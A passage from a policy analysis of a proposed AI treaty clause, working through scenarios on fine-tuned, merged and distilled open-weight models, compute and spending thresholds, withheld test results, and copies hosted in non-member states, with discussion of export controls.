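The clause is less clear when B's adapter scores 57 with A's base and 63 with a version of that base that C publishes later. B did not recommend the combination, and C did not make the adapter. Someone who posts instructions for loading the two together has published only text. Until B learns of the combination, nobody has broken the rules. The authorities could order platforms to remove either file, but the clause does not specify which. Removing the one with fewer other users would be sensible.

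### A merge of two lawful models

B and C each fine-tune A's base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and D merges their models. The total compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, counting A's training run once, so the merged model is below the compute threshold. But B and C each spent about $500,000 modifying A's base. The few hundred dollars D spent on the merge bring total spending on modifications above $1 million, so D needs a capability test.

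If B and C had each used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and D could not publish it, even though both parent models are lawful. D's own computation is far below 10^22 FLOP, so D could claim the exemption for small changes if paragraph 2 had no special rule for merges. Under that rule, the added compute is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the exemption does not apply. B and C have no duty to prevent the merge.

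D may not be able to do this arithmetic if a parent's publisher kept no records. An annex could then assume the most training plausible for a model of that size. At the platform check's limit of 100 trillion tokens, a seven-billion-parameter model would count as 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. A 100-billion-parameter model would count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so D could not use it without better evidence. This rule would be severe for large models, but publishers could avoid it by keeping records.

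### A student of a closed model

F trains a student from scratch with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, using the outputs of E's closed model. If E's model only wrote text for F, the cumulative count barely rises. F's training cost about $7 million, so F must obtain a capability test and cannot publish if the student scores 60 or more. If E's model scored all of F's training tokens, the count rises to 1.17 × 10^25 and F cannot publish, whatever the student's test result.

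The $1 million limit also separates F from the schoolchild who trains a tiny model on bedtime stories. At MIRI's price, $1 million buys about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute threshold, and the schoolchild uses almost no compute.

As suggested earlier, E is liable only if it was careless about mass collection of its outputs or knowingly licensed them for training a student model above the threshold. Reasonable precautions will change as people find new ways to disguise their accounts, so the technical body would have to keep updating its guidance.

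Proving that F used E's model may be impossible, because methods for detecting an unmarked teacher are unreliable. This matters less for the release itself, because F has to obtain the test based on what it spent, whoever the teacher was. Proof is still needed to count the scoring or to hold E responsible.

### A developer that knew about a cheap fine-tune

Before releasing its base model, A finds that $50,000 of fine-tuning raises the model's score to 63. A does not tell the independent tester, whose own best attempt reaches only 57. A releases the model, and B later discovers the same fine-tune and uploads the result.

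A broke paragraph 4 by withholding its result, and it shares liability for B's derivative. B relied on a published test and spent much less than the budget, so it owes no fine if it had no reason to suspect a problem. If B had measured the score of 63 itself before uploading, it would have had such a reason and would have needed a test.

Deciding what a company knows is the hard part. One engineer may have run the experiment and never told the managers who dealt with the tester. National laws differ on when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. The treaty could avoid some disputes over this by requiring developers to log every fine-tuning experiment on a model intended for release and give the tester the full log.

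A developer would gain little by not running such experiments, because the tester has to try anyway, and the developer would risk failing the test after paying for the whole training run.

### A mirror in a state outside the treaty

B publishes a derivative above the threshold, and H removes it after an official notice. A website in state N, which never joined the treaty, still offers a copy.

The clause still applies to B, and to anyone in a member state who sends the file to N's website or uploads it again to H. Because paragraph 3 covers nationals abroad, the clause would also apply if B travelled to N and uploaded the file there. But it imposes no duty on N or its website, and it does not cover someone in a member state who only downloads the file, because that person has not published anything. Adding "transfer" to the prohibition, as Miotti does, would also cover sending the file privately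 to someone in N.

Export controls seem the natural way for the United States to stop a file from reaching N, since the government already has the power and can use it quickly. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic came as an unpublished letter. A second letter exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Anthropic's Fable model returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

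That worked because Anthropic still held the weights. American export controls have largely not covered published weights. The Biden administration's rule exempted them. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule's allowance for added training also exempted virtually all derivatives. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on exporting models.

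Officials made the exemption because they thought the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as the same post quotes them. A supporter of the treaty can reply that "currently" referred to the models of January 2025, and that a government can revise such a judgement. A new rule could require a licence before B uploads anything that people in N can download. It could do little about the mirror, because by then the file is already abroad. Khawam argues that export controls on open models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Here those are probably B's upload and the specialised chips that people in N would need to run a very large model.

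The If Anyone Builds It draft uses chips in this way, with a presumption against selling them to states outside the treaty. It also allows members to take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone developing or deploying superintelligence. That power probably would not cover N's website, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, and the website has trained nothing. Attacking a country over a copied file would also be hard to call proportionate.

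States outside the treaty matter even more as a source of base models. National Law Review reports that roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. If China stayed out, its larger base models would have no treaty test, and paragraph 3 would require a test from every student in a member state who adapted one. The same would apply to large models published before the treaty.

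The technical body could solve most of this by testing popular foreign and old base models itself, at up to $1 million each. If a model passed, its cheap derivatives could go online without further tests. If it failed, publishers in member states would still need a test for each derivative, while developers in N would not. American startups would object. The Atlantic Council cites a July 2026 letter in which the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other signatories warned that denying American companies models available abroad would raise their costs and leave foreign competitors free to use them. Nearly half of the founders who answered Y Combinator's survey used open-weight models in their products.
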